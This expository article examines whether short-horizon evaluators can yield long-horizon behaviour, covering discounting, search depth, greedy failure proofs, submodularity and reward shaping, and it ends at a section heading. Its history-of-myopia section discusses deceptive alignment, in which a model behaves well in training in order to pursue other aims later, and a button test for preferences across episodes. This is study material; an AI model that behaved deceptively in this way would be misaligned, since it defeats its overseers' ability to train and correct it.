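# Myopia in planning and search: can short-horizon evaluators produce long-horizon behaviour?

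## What is a short-horizon evaluator, and what counts as long-horizon behaviour?

Myopia, in research on planning and machine learning, means choosing actions by their near-term effects, with little or no weight given to later ones. The subject matters because many AI systems generate several candidate actions, score each one, and carry out the one that scores best. Even if the score covers only the next moment or two, such a system can sometimes pursue a plan whose benefits arrive much later. Much of the confusion about when this is possible comes from people using "myopic" for short-sightedness in different parts of a system.

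Engineers mostly regard myopia as a defect. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the failures of language-model agents on long tasks to choosing each step only by how good it looks locally. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have often hoped for more myopia. An agent that never gives up anything now for a later gain seems, at least at first sight, to have no motive to behave well during training so that it can misbehave afterwards.

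### Rewards, values and a seed

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The program, or *agent*, starts in a *state*, which is everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (possibly zero) and arrives in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state until the task ends and the environment resets.

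Suppose an agent has one seed. It can sell the seed now for 1 coin, which ends the episode, or plant it. A planted seed dies unless the agent waters it at each of the next two steps, and the second watering earns 10 coins. If coins are the reward, selling yields the sequence 1, 0, 0, and planting with both waterings yields 0, 0, 10.

Whether selling or planting is better depends on how much a coin two steps away is worth today. This is usually set by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent then compares discounted sums of the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. Selling is worth 1 coin and planting is worth 10γ², so planting is better when γ exceeds 1/√10, or about 0.32. Planting is worth 8.1 coins when γ is 0.9, but only 0.4 when γ is 0.2.

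A *value function* is a forecast of the total future reward from a state, or from an action in a state, given a policy for the steps that follow. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy is to water whenever there is a planted seed. A seed that has been watered once is worth 10, because the next action brings in the harvest. A seed that has not yet been watered is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and planting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each figure is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, so one can work backwards from the harvest to the first decision.

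### Generators and evaluators

In a system that proposes and then selects, the *generator* proposes candidate actions or plans, and the *evaluator* scores them so that the system can select one. For the seed, the generator proposes "sell" and "plant", and the evaluator gives each a number. The generator also affects the outcome. The system can't select planting if the generator never proposes it, and the scores make no difference if planting is the only proposal.

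The planner in *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) is a current example. Before the agent acts, the planner builds a list of sub-goals, one at a time. One call to a language model proposes the next sub-goal, and a separate call evaluates the resulting partial plan. A partial plan's overall score is the product of the evaluations it has received at each length so far. The planner keeps the few best partial plans and extends them, a procedure called beam search. A *greedy* variant keeps only one partial plan at each depth, chosen from six proposed continuations. The two variants use a similar number of model calls per episode, at most 42 for the wider search and at most 48 for the greedy one.

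Wang and colleagues define the greedy rule generally as taking, in each state, the action with the highest score for that single transition. Beam search keeps several candidates but still ranks them by these step-wise scores. What they call lookahead differs in kind because the agent simulates part of the way down each path and uses the results in choosing its first move.

### Search, scoring and training

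"How far ahead does the system look?" could be a question about its search, its score or its training, and the answer may be different for each.

*Search depth* is the number of future steps the system simulates before it scores a candidate. Suppose the seed-holder adds up undiscounted coins along each simulated path. At a depth of one, selling earns 1 coin and planting earns 0, so it sells. At a depth of two, it simulates planting and one watering, which still earn nothing, so it sells. At a depth of three, the simulation first includes the harvest, so planting earns 10 coins against 1 for selling, and it plants.

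The *scoring horizon* is how far into the future a score accounts for consequences. It can extend much further than the search does. For example, an evaluator that scores planting at 8.1 simulates only the planting, but the score reflects a harvest two steps later. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) describes this kind of scorer for chains of reasoning. The search uses it on unfinished chains, but its training labels record whether each chain's final answer was correct.

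| How the agent scores the options | Search depth | Scoring horizon | Sell | Plant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate coins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sell |
| Coins over two simulated steps | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Sell |
| Coins over three simulated steps | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 | Plant |
| Three simulated steps, γ = 0.2 | 3 | 3, with little weight on the last | 1 | 0.4 | Sell |
| Forecast of value, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8.1 | Plant |

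Strictly, a short-horizon evaluator is one whose scoring horizon is short, regardless of how deep the search is. The last two rows of the table show this: the evaluator in the last row is not short-horizon even though the search is shallow, while the one above it is short-horizon despite deep search, because its score gives almost no weight to the future.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which heavy discounting made an agent choose small immediate rewards even though its search could reach a much larger one. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required taking another action six times in a row. It knew the environment perfectly and searched ten steps ahead, far enough to find the larger reward. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.4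 or below, it took the 4 every time and collected a total of 792 over 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always pursued the 1,000 and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because the search was approximate and the options were nearly equal in value.

*Human irrationality* (2021), which models short-sighted people, distinguishes a planner with a low discount factor γ from one that counts rewards in full for h steps and ignores all later ones. The two behave identically when γ is 0 and h is 1, but at intermediate values they respond differently to large delayed rewards. A seed-holder with h at 2 sells, and would still sell if the harvest were worth a million coins. A seed-holder with γ at 0.2 also sells, but would keep the seed for a harvest of more than 25 coins, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. A large enough reward can therefore overcome discounting, but not a hard cut-off.

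The *optimisation horizon* is how many later rewards training credits to an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines myopic optimisation as ignoring every reward after the immediate one, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. If we train the seed-holder this way on coins alone, it may reach the harvest by chance many times, but the 10 coins will reinforce only the second watering. Planting gets credit for the 0 coins it earned immediately and selling gets credit for 1, so the agent learns to sell.

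If an overseer who understands gardening awards 5 points for planting as soon as it happens, the agent learns to plant, even though training still credits each action only with its immediate reward. The optimisation horizon is one step, but the score used in training reflects a harvest two steps later. Farquhar and colleagues build their method on this combination and call the overseer's judgement *approval*, which must be given without waiting for the action's actual consequences. The reverse is just as easy to construct. An agent trained on full three-step returns can learn a policy that plants immediately without simulating anything, which gives it a long optimisation horizon with a search depth of zero.

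These lengths are all counted in steps, and the size of a step is a choice. A claim that a system looks only one step ahead is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much a step can include. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the environment returns a reward or a response on which the agent could base its next action, so a single step could be one word or an entire computer program. If the seed-holder could submit "plant, water, water" as one action, an evaluator that counts only immediate coins would score it at 10 coins against 1 and select it.

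### How "myopia" entered alignment research

Control theorists used the word "myopic" before AI safety researchers did. They call a policy myopic when it takes the action with the best expected immediate reward, and they study when such a policy is good enough. Alignment researchers took up the word around 2019. Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, from August 2019, is among the early posts listed on *Myopia*, the subject's index page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the discussion. Hubinger used "myopic" to describe an agent that considers only how best to answer the question it is given, and not the long-term consequences of the answer. Myopia appealed as a protection against deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates during training in order to pursue other aims later. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* also uses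 the adjective, in a design named Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) widened Hubinger's notion of myopia a month later. Demski asked why so many learning systems seem to optimise through some channels of influence and ignore others. He gave supervised learning, in which a model learns to match given answers to given questions, as an example of myopia. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse and thereby make a later question much easier. The loss on the first question penalises the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. The gain on the later question rewards the parts that exploit the easier question, which may not be the parts that made it easier. Over many updates, the network tends to stop making the sacrifice, although Demski allowed that the behaviour could survive if the same parts did both jobs. Reinforcement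 learning differs because it tracks how actions help across time. Demski called these ideas "very rough intuitions", and "myopia" still referred to a cluster of related ideas more than a single property.

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (LessWrong, July 2020) narrowed the term again. Ngo calls a learner myopic if training pushes it to maximise the reward at the next time step, with γ set to 0. This definition covers how an agent is trained but leaves open how it thinks, and Ngo complained that nobody had specified "myopic thinking" very well. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) accepted the distinction but wanted *myopic cognition*, meaning that the model's own reasoning gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon. They granted that *myopic training* might produce this but would not be sufficient for it, and that it was unclear exactly what myopic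 cognition is.

The seed example shows how an agent's training and its reasoning can have different horizons. An agent that meets many kinds of seed, some worth planting and some not, will earn the most points for planting if it predicts the overseer's verdicts well. One good way to do that is to work out the waterings, the harvest and its price, as the overseer does. Such an agent reasons about later steps although its training never credited it with a later reward. Whether it also comes to have the harvest as a goal is a separate question, since an agent can compute a distant outcome without giving it weight. Conversely, the agent that plants on sight had far-sighted training but need not represent the future at all. Demski had already noted a more worrying mismatch, in which a system gives myopic responses throughout training but has less myopic internal values.

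This literature also uses "myopia" for two different horizons. An agent with *per-step* myopia considers only the immediate reward of each action, while one with *per-episode* myopia considers all reward up to the end of the episode and none after it. If γ is high enough, a seed-holder that is myopic only per episode will plant, because the harvest falls within the same episode. Episodes ordinarily do not affect one another, so a preference about later episodes would not show in the agent's behaviour. Testing for one requires an action whose cost falls in a later episode, and Xu and Hubinger describe a toy environment with such an action. The agent can press a button that gives it +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that is myopic across episodes presses the button. An agent that refrains may be giving up reward now for reward later, which Xu and Hubinger take to be the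 structure of deception.

Demski observes that discounting also creates a soft boundary, because rewards far enough in the future matter so little that they might as well belong to another episode.

### A test for long-horizon behaviour

Long-horizon behaviour means choosing an action that is worse now for the sake of its effects many steps later. We can detect it only when the best action in the short term differs from the best action in the long term, and in many situations they are the same. *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels* (2013) studies an agent that picks one of several channels at every step, indefinitely, to maximise its total discounted reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is to pick the channel with the highest expected immediate reward, so we could not tell from an agent's optimal play whether it looks ahead.

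Wang and colleagues deliberately create the needed conflict. Their agents answer questions by moving link by link through a graph of facts. Some of the available moves are what the researchers call myopic traps, which have the best step-wise score but lead into regions where the final outcome is poor. The researchers record whether the agent takes the trap at its first decision. This is a sensible place to measure, because when they forced a correct first move, the selection methods went on to perform equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. Selling the seed is a trap of this kind for an evaluator that counts immediate coins.

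"Worse now" has to mean a lower immediate reward, not a lower score from the evaluator. A far-sighted evaluator's score already includes the harvest, so an agent that plants the seed gives up a coin without choosing a lower-scoring action. How many steps count as "many" is a matter of degree. The seed's two-step wait isn't long, but a search that looks only one step past the immediate choice still misses the harvest.

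Behaviour can be coherent over time and still fail the test. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) still produce coherent paragraphs. Such a paragraph may involve some foresight inside the model, but its coherence doesn't establish that the model accepted a worse word early on for the sake of a later sentence. In a clearer case, Lamont and colleagues checked at each step whether their agent's action matched its plan from the step before. With ordinary discounting it always did, at every value of γ they tried, including those at which the agent was short-sighted enough to take the small reward 200 steps in a row.

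A long plan is not enough to make behaviour long-horizon either. In another run, the agent used hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and slowly after that. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and then begin the six actions that lead to the large one. At the next step, it took the small reward again and postponed the six actions. All 200 of its actions departed from the previous plan, and its total was 792, the same as for the agent that never planned for the large reward. Its behaviour was myopic even though its plans covered many steps, so the test for long-horizon behaviour has to be based on the actions taken.

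We can also test whether an agent acts for the sake of a later payoff by changing that payoff and seeing whether its choice changes. If the harvest is cut from 10 coins to none, an agent that was planting for the coins should now sell. If it keeps planting, it may have a fixed habit, a generator that proposes nothing else, or another goal that planting happens to satisfy. Passing the test shows only how the agent behaves. As Xu and Hubinger remark, any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal, and an agent could refrain from pressing the button in their example simply because it wants not to press it at that moment.

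## When does picking the best-scoring next step rule out a long-term plan?

An agent that always takes the best-scoring next step misses a long-term plan whenever the plan's first step scores below some alternative. How often that happens depends on what the score measures, so any proof that this greedy strategy fails must make an assumption about the score. Wang and colleagues assume almost nothing about it and design environments in which it is misleading. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) assume that the score measures only the information an agent can gain within a fixed number of steps, and get a stronger result.

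### Environments built to defeat a score

For any score that ranks action a above action b in some state, and any number M, however large, Wang and colleagues construct an environment in which an agent that always takes the higher-scoring action earns 0 while the best policy earns M. Neither a nor b earns anything immediately. Each leads to a state with only one available action, which ends the task and earns 0 after a and M after b. The greedy agent takes a because it scores higher, and then cannot go back to b.

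Keeping more candidates doesn't help if the same score ranks them. Suppose the agent uses beam search, which keeps the B best partial plans. Wang and colleagues give it B + 1 decoy actions (nine for a beam of eight) that score 1 and lead nowhere, and one good action that scores 0 and leads to M. The decoys fill the beam, so the search drops the good action after one step.

Simulation does help. In the environment with a and b, an agent that simulates each action and the one after it, and adds up the actual rewards, gets 0 for a and M for b. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead because it looks one step past the candidate. (In an appendix, they use a lookahead of one to mean adding up only one reward, which would not distinguish a from b.) The appendix also shows that deeper lookahead can fail in the same way. If each reward arrives one step after the agent stops counting, an agent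 that adds up k rewards can miss ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ of them in an episode of H steps. Over 31 steps, the agent can miss ten rewards if k is 2 and five if k is 5.

All of these proofs fix the score first and then choose an environment where it fails. If we move M from b to a, the same score becomes perfect. The proofs therefore show that no fixed score works in every environment, but not that there is an environment where every one-step score fails. In the environment with a and b, a value function would succeed, because it would score b at M and a at 0.

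Wang and colleagues say they do not assume that the score reflects future return, but their proposition on lookahead is broader than its proof supports. They state that in some environments *any* policy based only on step-wise scores earns nothing, while the proof covers only scores that rank a above b. The proof therefore supports their conclusion that "planning capability cannot be reduced to step-wise reasoning" for scores that leave out the future, but not for one-step selection in general.

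### Do real scores mislead?

The propositions do not show whether the scores agents actually use are misleading in this way. Wang and colleagues examined this using a graph of facts from Freebase, a large database of entities and the relations between them. They supplied each question with a piece of the graph that contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. They kept the language model, the agent framework and the evaluation signal fixed, and changed only how the agent selected its moves.

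The researchers tested the greedy agent alongside a beam search that kept eight partial paths and a lookahead agent that followed each candidate for two steps and added up the step scores. They identified the myopic traps in advance by checking which top-scoring moves cut off the answer or made the route to it much longer. They required every question to have at least one safe alternative.

They also tested their own planner, FLARE, which builds a tree of simulated paths and runs more simulations on branches that have had good results. By default it runs 16 simulations per decision, each up to three steps deep, over at most eight actions that a language model proposes. A language model then rates whole paths by comparing them. FLARE values an action by the average rating of the paths that pass through it, takes only the best next action, and plans again from the new state.

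| Selection method | Trap chosen at first step | Average step of first error | Answer reached after an error | Accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The middle three columns combine three sets of questions. The last column shows the average over four language models and two agent frameworks for the set whose questions typically need two to four links. Accuracy rose in the same order on the other two sets, from 78.2% for greedy selection to 89.9% for FLARE on WebQSP, and from 76.5% to 87.8% on GrailQA.

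Comparing greedy selection with lookahead gives the clearest test of search depth, because both use the same step scores. Looking two steps ahead more than halved the rate of first-step traps and raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. FLARE added another 5 to 6 points, but it also rated the whole path instead of summing step scores, so its advantage over lookahead can't be credited to deeper search alone.

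Beam search fell into early traps more often than greedy selection did but answered more questions correctly, which is puzzling if early traps explain everything. Wang and colleagues attribute its higher trap rate to accumulated step scores amplifying local appeal. The best evidence that the first move matters is still the experiment in which the researchers forced it. However, they report that result without figures, and their claim that every method failed after a forced trap is hard to reconcile with traps that only lengthen the route.

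The researchers read 50 failed runs for each method and dataset and found that greedy selection and beam search failed mostly because of bad early moves, while FLARE more often went in circles or stopped too soon. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FLARE raised the success rate of a standard step-by-step agent from 61.3% to 77.8%. A policy trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting reached 77.4%, so explicit tree search at decision time is evidently not the only way to perform well on such tasks.

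### Preparation that is worth nothing to the evaluator

Hassoon and Dredze study systems that automate scientific research by repeatedly choosing the next experiment. Some actions, such as building an instrument or calibrating an assay, reveal nothing about the question but make a later measurement possible. An evaluator that scores actions by the information they yield in the near future gives these preparatory steps no credit.

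Their theorem concerns an evaluator with a fixed search depth d whose score meets three conditions:

- The score depends only on an action's cost and on the observations that could follow within d steps.
- At equal cost, more informative observations never score lower.
- An action that yields some information about the question always scores above one that yields none, whatever the two cost.

Expected information gain divided by cost, a standard rule in experimental design, meets all three. Expected information gain *minus* cost may not, because a very low-cost preparation could outscore a high-cost test that reveals almost nothing.

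For any such d, Hassoon and Dredze set the following task. The agent must answer a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start, and may stop once its confidence reaches 1 − ε. A direct test is always available. It costs 1 and gives the right answer with probability (1 + γ)/2, where γ is the strength of the signal. There is also a chain of d + 1 preparatory steps, each costing c and each requiring the one before it. Completing the chain unlocks a precise test, which costs 1 and is always right. The proof is short:

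1. At the start, the result of the precise test is d + 2 steps away, counting the preparations and the test itself. No sequence of d actions reaches it.
2. Within d steps, then, the first preparation leads to exactly the same observations as an action that costs c and does nothing. The two must get the same score.
3. Doing nothing yields no information, and the direct test yields some. The direct test must therefore score higher.
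4. After the direct test, the precise test is still just as far away, so the same comparison comes out the same way. The agent never takes the first preparatory step.
5. Using only direct tests, the agent needs a number of them that grows in proportion to log(1/ε)/γ². The prepared route costs (d + 1)c + 1 however weak the signal is. Making γ small enough therefore makes the agent's expected cost any multiple of the best possible cost.

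The order of the quantifiers matters here. For every depth there is a task that defeats it, but no single task in this family defeats every depth. An evaluator with a depth of d + 2 would reach the precise test in the task above, and whoever wanted to defeat it would have to set a longer one. If the preparations in some field never run to more than three steps, an evaluator that searches four steps ahead has nothing to fear from this theorem. (A chain of d steps would already be long enough to hide the precise test, so the construction has one step to spare.)

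This result is stronger than the one about a and b because, once d is fixed, every score that meets the conditions fails on the same task. It also holds however the candidates are generated. Even if a generator proposed the first preparation at every turn, the evaluator would reject it whenever the direct test was also available. The generator could change the outcome only by withholding the direct test or by combining the whole chain into one action, which would bring the precise result within the horizon.

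The conditions exclude many scores in use. A language model asked to rate experiments may rate building a microscope highly simply because it has learned that microscopes are useful. Hassoon and Dredze explicitly exempt unrestricted learned scores like this, and the theorem applies to them only to the extent that they approximate an information-based rule. The theorem also does not cover evaluators that forecast long-term value or give separate credit for new capabilities.

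An agent can also solve the basic task by occasionally acting at random, because it will eventually complete the chain by luck. To prevent this, Hassoon and Dredze add many useless preparations at every stage, so that a random choice is rarely the right one. They give only a proof sketch that the loss is then unbounded again.

### The cost of skipping two preparations

Suppose the evaluator has a depth of 1, the two preparatory steps cost 5 each, the direct test has a signal strength of 0.1, and the agent needs to be 99% confident. The prepared route costs 5 + 5 + 1 = 11.

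The direct test is right 55% of the time. One test yields about 0.007 bits of information at a cost of 1, while the first preparation yields 0 bits at a cost of 5. The evaluator therefore keeps picking the test.

Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and each "no" divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on how far one answer leads the other. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. A lead of 22 gives odds of about 83 to 1 and a lead of 23 gives about 101 to 1, so the agent stops when either answer is 23 ahead.

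The correct answer's lead is a random walk that rises by 1 with probability 0.55 and falls by 1 with probability 0.45, so it gains 0.1 per test on average. When the walk stops, the correct answer is ahead by 23 with probability 101/102 (about 0.990) and behind by 23 with probability 0.010, so the average final lead is 23 × (0.990 − 0.010), or about 22.5. The average final lead equals the average gain per test times the expected number of tests (Wald's identity), so the agent needs about 22.5/0.1 = 225 tests on average. The lower bound in Hassoon and Dredze's proof is 224 for these numbers.

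The myopic agent therefore uses about 20 times as much effort as it needs to. With a signal strength of 0.01 it would use around 22,500, while the prepared route would still take 11. Above a signal strength of roughly 0.45, direct testing takes less than 11, so the evaluator's choice is correct even though the preparation is invisible to it.

### CG-Plan

Hassoon and Dredze's remedy is CG-Plan, a planner that scores an action by its cost plus an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate includes the cost of gathering the remaining evidence and the cost of the lowest-cost set of missing preparations, which CG-Plan finds using a graph of what each action requires. If the direct route has a lower estimated cost, CG-Plan uses that estimate instead.

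In the worked example, an exact version of this score would give the first preparation 5 + 6 = 11, because one more preparation and the precise test remain. It would give the direct test 1 + 11 = 12, because a single weak result leaves the agent almost where it started. The agent chooses the lower total, so it prepares. The version of CG-Plan that Hassoon and Dredze tested also compares only single next steps, so its foresight comes entirely from the score.

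The experiments tested CG-Plan on simulated logic circuits. The agent could use a little of its budget to measure a circuit's outputs, which gave a weak signal about its interior, or build tools in sequence to measure the interior directly. With a budget of 30 units, two tools to build at 3 units each, and a signal strength of 0.02, CG-Plan reached the required confidence in all 100 circuits, using 9.2 units on average. A selector that maximised immediate information per unit of budget never built a tool and failed in all 100. Its success rate rose to 41% at a signal strength of 0.04 and 100% at 0.08, and where the signal was strong it used less of the budget than CG-Plan.

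Without the estimate's term for preparations, the planner never built anything and failed in all 20 circuits. Without the term for evidence, it built the right tools but then wasted its budget on uninformative measurements, and again failed in all 20.

A planner that searched H steps ahead succeeded exactly when the task needed fewer than H preparations, as the theorem implies. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Hassoon and Dredze programmed that planner to start preparing only if the precise test lay within its horizon. They also measured how many possibilities a full search would examine per decision with 11 available actions: 135 when looking two steps ahead, 1,571 for three and 18,661 for four.

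Sampling some of the possible futures took less computation than examining all of them. A standard sampling search solved the two-tool task with 300 simulations per decision, but needed 3,000 when there were five tools to build. Both this search and CG-Plan received a correct account of which tools unlocked which measurements. Researchers in real laboratories often have to discover this themselves, and Hassoon and Dredze say that learning it is a major prerequisite for using CG-Plan outside constructed tests.

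### When greedy choice is nearly optimal

For some problems, greedy choice comes with a guarantee. Suppose an agent has to place k sensors so as to cover as much ground as possible. A new sensor adds less when there are already many others, because their ranges overlap. This property of diminishing returns is called *submodularity*. Formally, a function f that assigns a value to each set of items is submodular if

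f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

whenever A is a subset of B and the item e lies outside B. If f also starts at zero and never falls when the agent adds an item, then choosing the best next item each time achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, or about 63%. (The e in 1 − 1/e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not an item.) George Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978.

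At any point, adding all k sensors of the best arrangement would close the gap between the agent's current coverage and the optimum. Because returns diminish, the sensors' separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so one of them closes at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, which is never more than 1/e.

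*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extends the guarantee to agents that observe the result of each choice, such as whether a sensor works, before making the next. The guarantee requires that the expected benefit of each action not increase as observations accumulate. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) relaxes this requirement by measuring how nearly a problem satisfies it, and proves guarantees for a substantially wider class of problems.

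Preparation violates the requirement of diminishing returns because its returns increase. In Hassoon and Dredze's task, every preparation but the last adds nothing, and the last one unlocks the answer. In the seed example, planting is worth nothing without the waterings. The guarantees also assume that the agent can choose any item from the outset, but the precise test is unavailable at the start. Golovin and Krause show that when the requirement fails, problems can be extremely hard for any efficient algorithm, greedy or not, to solve even approximately, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

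In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) proved that a shorter search horizon can cause unbounded loss even when every action is available from the start. In their problem, an agent inspects items one at a time to find as many members of a rare class as it can. They prove that for any two search depths and any factor, there is a problem on which the deeper search outperforms the shallower one by that factor. Hassoon and Dredze present unbounded loss as a feature that distinguishes tasks with locked actions from earlier results, in which the loss is bounded, but the 2012 proof is an earlier exception.

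Suppose an agent may inspect two of three items. One is a target with probability 0.3. The other two are both targets with probability 0.25, and otherwise neither is. A greedy agent inspects the 0.3 item first and expects to find 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 targets in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead starts with one of the linked pair. If that item is a target, it inspects the other one, and if not, it switches to the 0.3 item, for an expected total of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.725. The greedy agent finds fewer targets on average because its score doesn't include the value of what an inspection would reveal about the remaining items.

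### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

A worst-case proof shows that a bad task exists, but it is little guide to how often an agent will meet one. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) strengthened earlier worst-case results for active search by proving that no efficient method can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal result. They then ran the greedy method on real data. Over 500 inspections in a search for active drug compounds, it found an average of 289 compounds with one way of describing the molecules and 255 with another. A planner that took the whole remaining budget into account found 303 and 276. Over 900 inspections of metal alloys, the greedy method averaged 798 finds and the planner 815.

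The greedy method thus achieved between 92% and 98% of what the far-sighted planner did. The optimum would take too much computation to find and may be higher than either result. Jiang and colleagues found a larger gap in an artificial problem with targets clustered in the centre and corners of a square. Their planner located about 40 more targets in 200 inspections than an agent that looked two steps ahead. That agent used the first half of its inspections on the central cluster and hardly ever found the corner clusters.

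The gap between a myopic rule and the optimal one can also be negligible. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) compares the two for deciding when to stop looking through search results. They stopped at the same point in at least about 99.5% of simulated sessions, even though one of the four test settings was chosen to make looking ahead as valuable as possible.

Neither the drug data nor the search sessions contain long chains of locked actions, so we can learn little from them about tasks that do. Hassoon and Dredze acknowledge that their own task and circuits don't establish how common such chains are in real science. They suggest looking at past discoveries. One could give a system only the evidence available before a known discovery and check whether the route to it ran through preparations that an information-based evaluator would have skipped.

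## How can a one-step score carry information about the distant future?

Greedy selection fails on the tasks above because the scores leave out what happens later. But a score for a single next step can reflect the distant future, as the forecast of 8.1 coins for planting the seed did. An agent with an exact forecast of this kind for every state does as well over the long term as any agent could, without simulating anything beyond its next action.

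### Why an exact value function makes search unnecessary

The argument uses an equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. Let V*(s) be the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total if the agent takes action a in s and acts optimally from then on. Then

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

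where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E[…] means the expected value. These equations extend the backwards calculation for the seed to any environment, with the agent taking the best action in every state.

Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest Q*. At the starting state s₀, the equation gives V*(s₀) = E[r₀ + γV*(s₁)]. The same equation holds at s₁, so we can substitute it and get V*(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V*(s₂)]. After n substitutions,

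V*(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(sₙ)].

The last term is zero once the episode has ended. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided that rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The rest is the total this agent collects, and it equals V*(s₀), the most any agent could collect.

An agent that stores Q* doesn't even need to know where its actions lead. An agent that stores V* has to predict the next state, which is a search depth of one. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same conclusion about training: if V* is added to the reward as a bonus, "even a myopic bandit algorithm" finds the optimal policy. (A bandit algorithm learns only which action brings the most immediate reward.)

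The proofs that any fixed score fails somewhere don't rule this out, because V* changes with the environment. However, someone has to compute V*. For the seed we could work backwards from the harvest, but in a large environment that calculation is itself a long-horizon planning problem. The agent can act without planning only because the planning was already done when the score was computed.

### Paying for the harvest in advance

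Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), which is a number for each state, with 0 for the end of the episode. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

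Over a whole episode these extras nearly all cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), discounted by γ because it comes a step later, so its −Φ(s₁) becomes −γΦ(s₁) and cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. The same cancellation through to the end of the episode leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

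Now let the potential be V* itself. The shaped reward for an action becomes r(s, a) + γV*(s′) − V*(s). On average this is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. For the seed without discounting, V* is 10 at every point before the harvest and 0 after the episode ends:

| Action | Coins now | V* before | V* after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the seed | 1 | 10 | 0 | −9 |
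| Plant it | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Water it the first time | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Water it the second time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a planted seed die | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Myopic training on coins would teach an agent to sell, but the same training on these rewards will teach it to plant, because 0 is more than −9. The difference of 9 equals the difference between the two totals in coins, 10 and 1. The course notes *Reward Shaping* remark that the value function of the reshaped problem is zero everywhere. The immediate reward already contains all the information about the future.

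Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that isn't a difference of potentials may make a worse policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless.) For example, if the seed-holder could dig up a planted seed and the designer gave 2 extra points for every planting, the agent could earn points forever by replanting the same seed. With a potential and no discounting, digging up the seed would lose exactly the points that planting it earned. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaping to extra rewards that weren't differences of potentials. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterised all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

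The guarantee holds only for an agent that adds up rewards over the whole task. Suppose the designer underestimates the value of a planted seed and gives it a potential of 0.5 from planting until harvest, and 0 before. Planting then brings an immediate reward of 0.5, and selling still brings 1. An agent that counts rewards over the whole task still learns to plant, but one that counts only immediate reward learns to sell. An agent with a shorter horizon therefore needs a more accurate potential.

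### A recommender that retrains on a long-term metric

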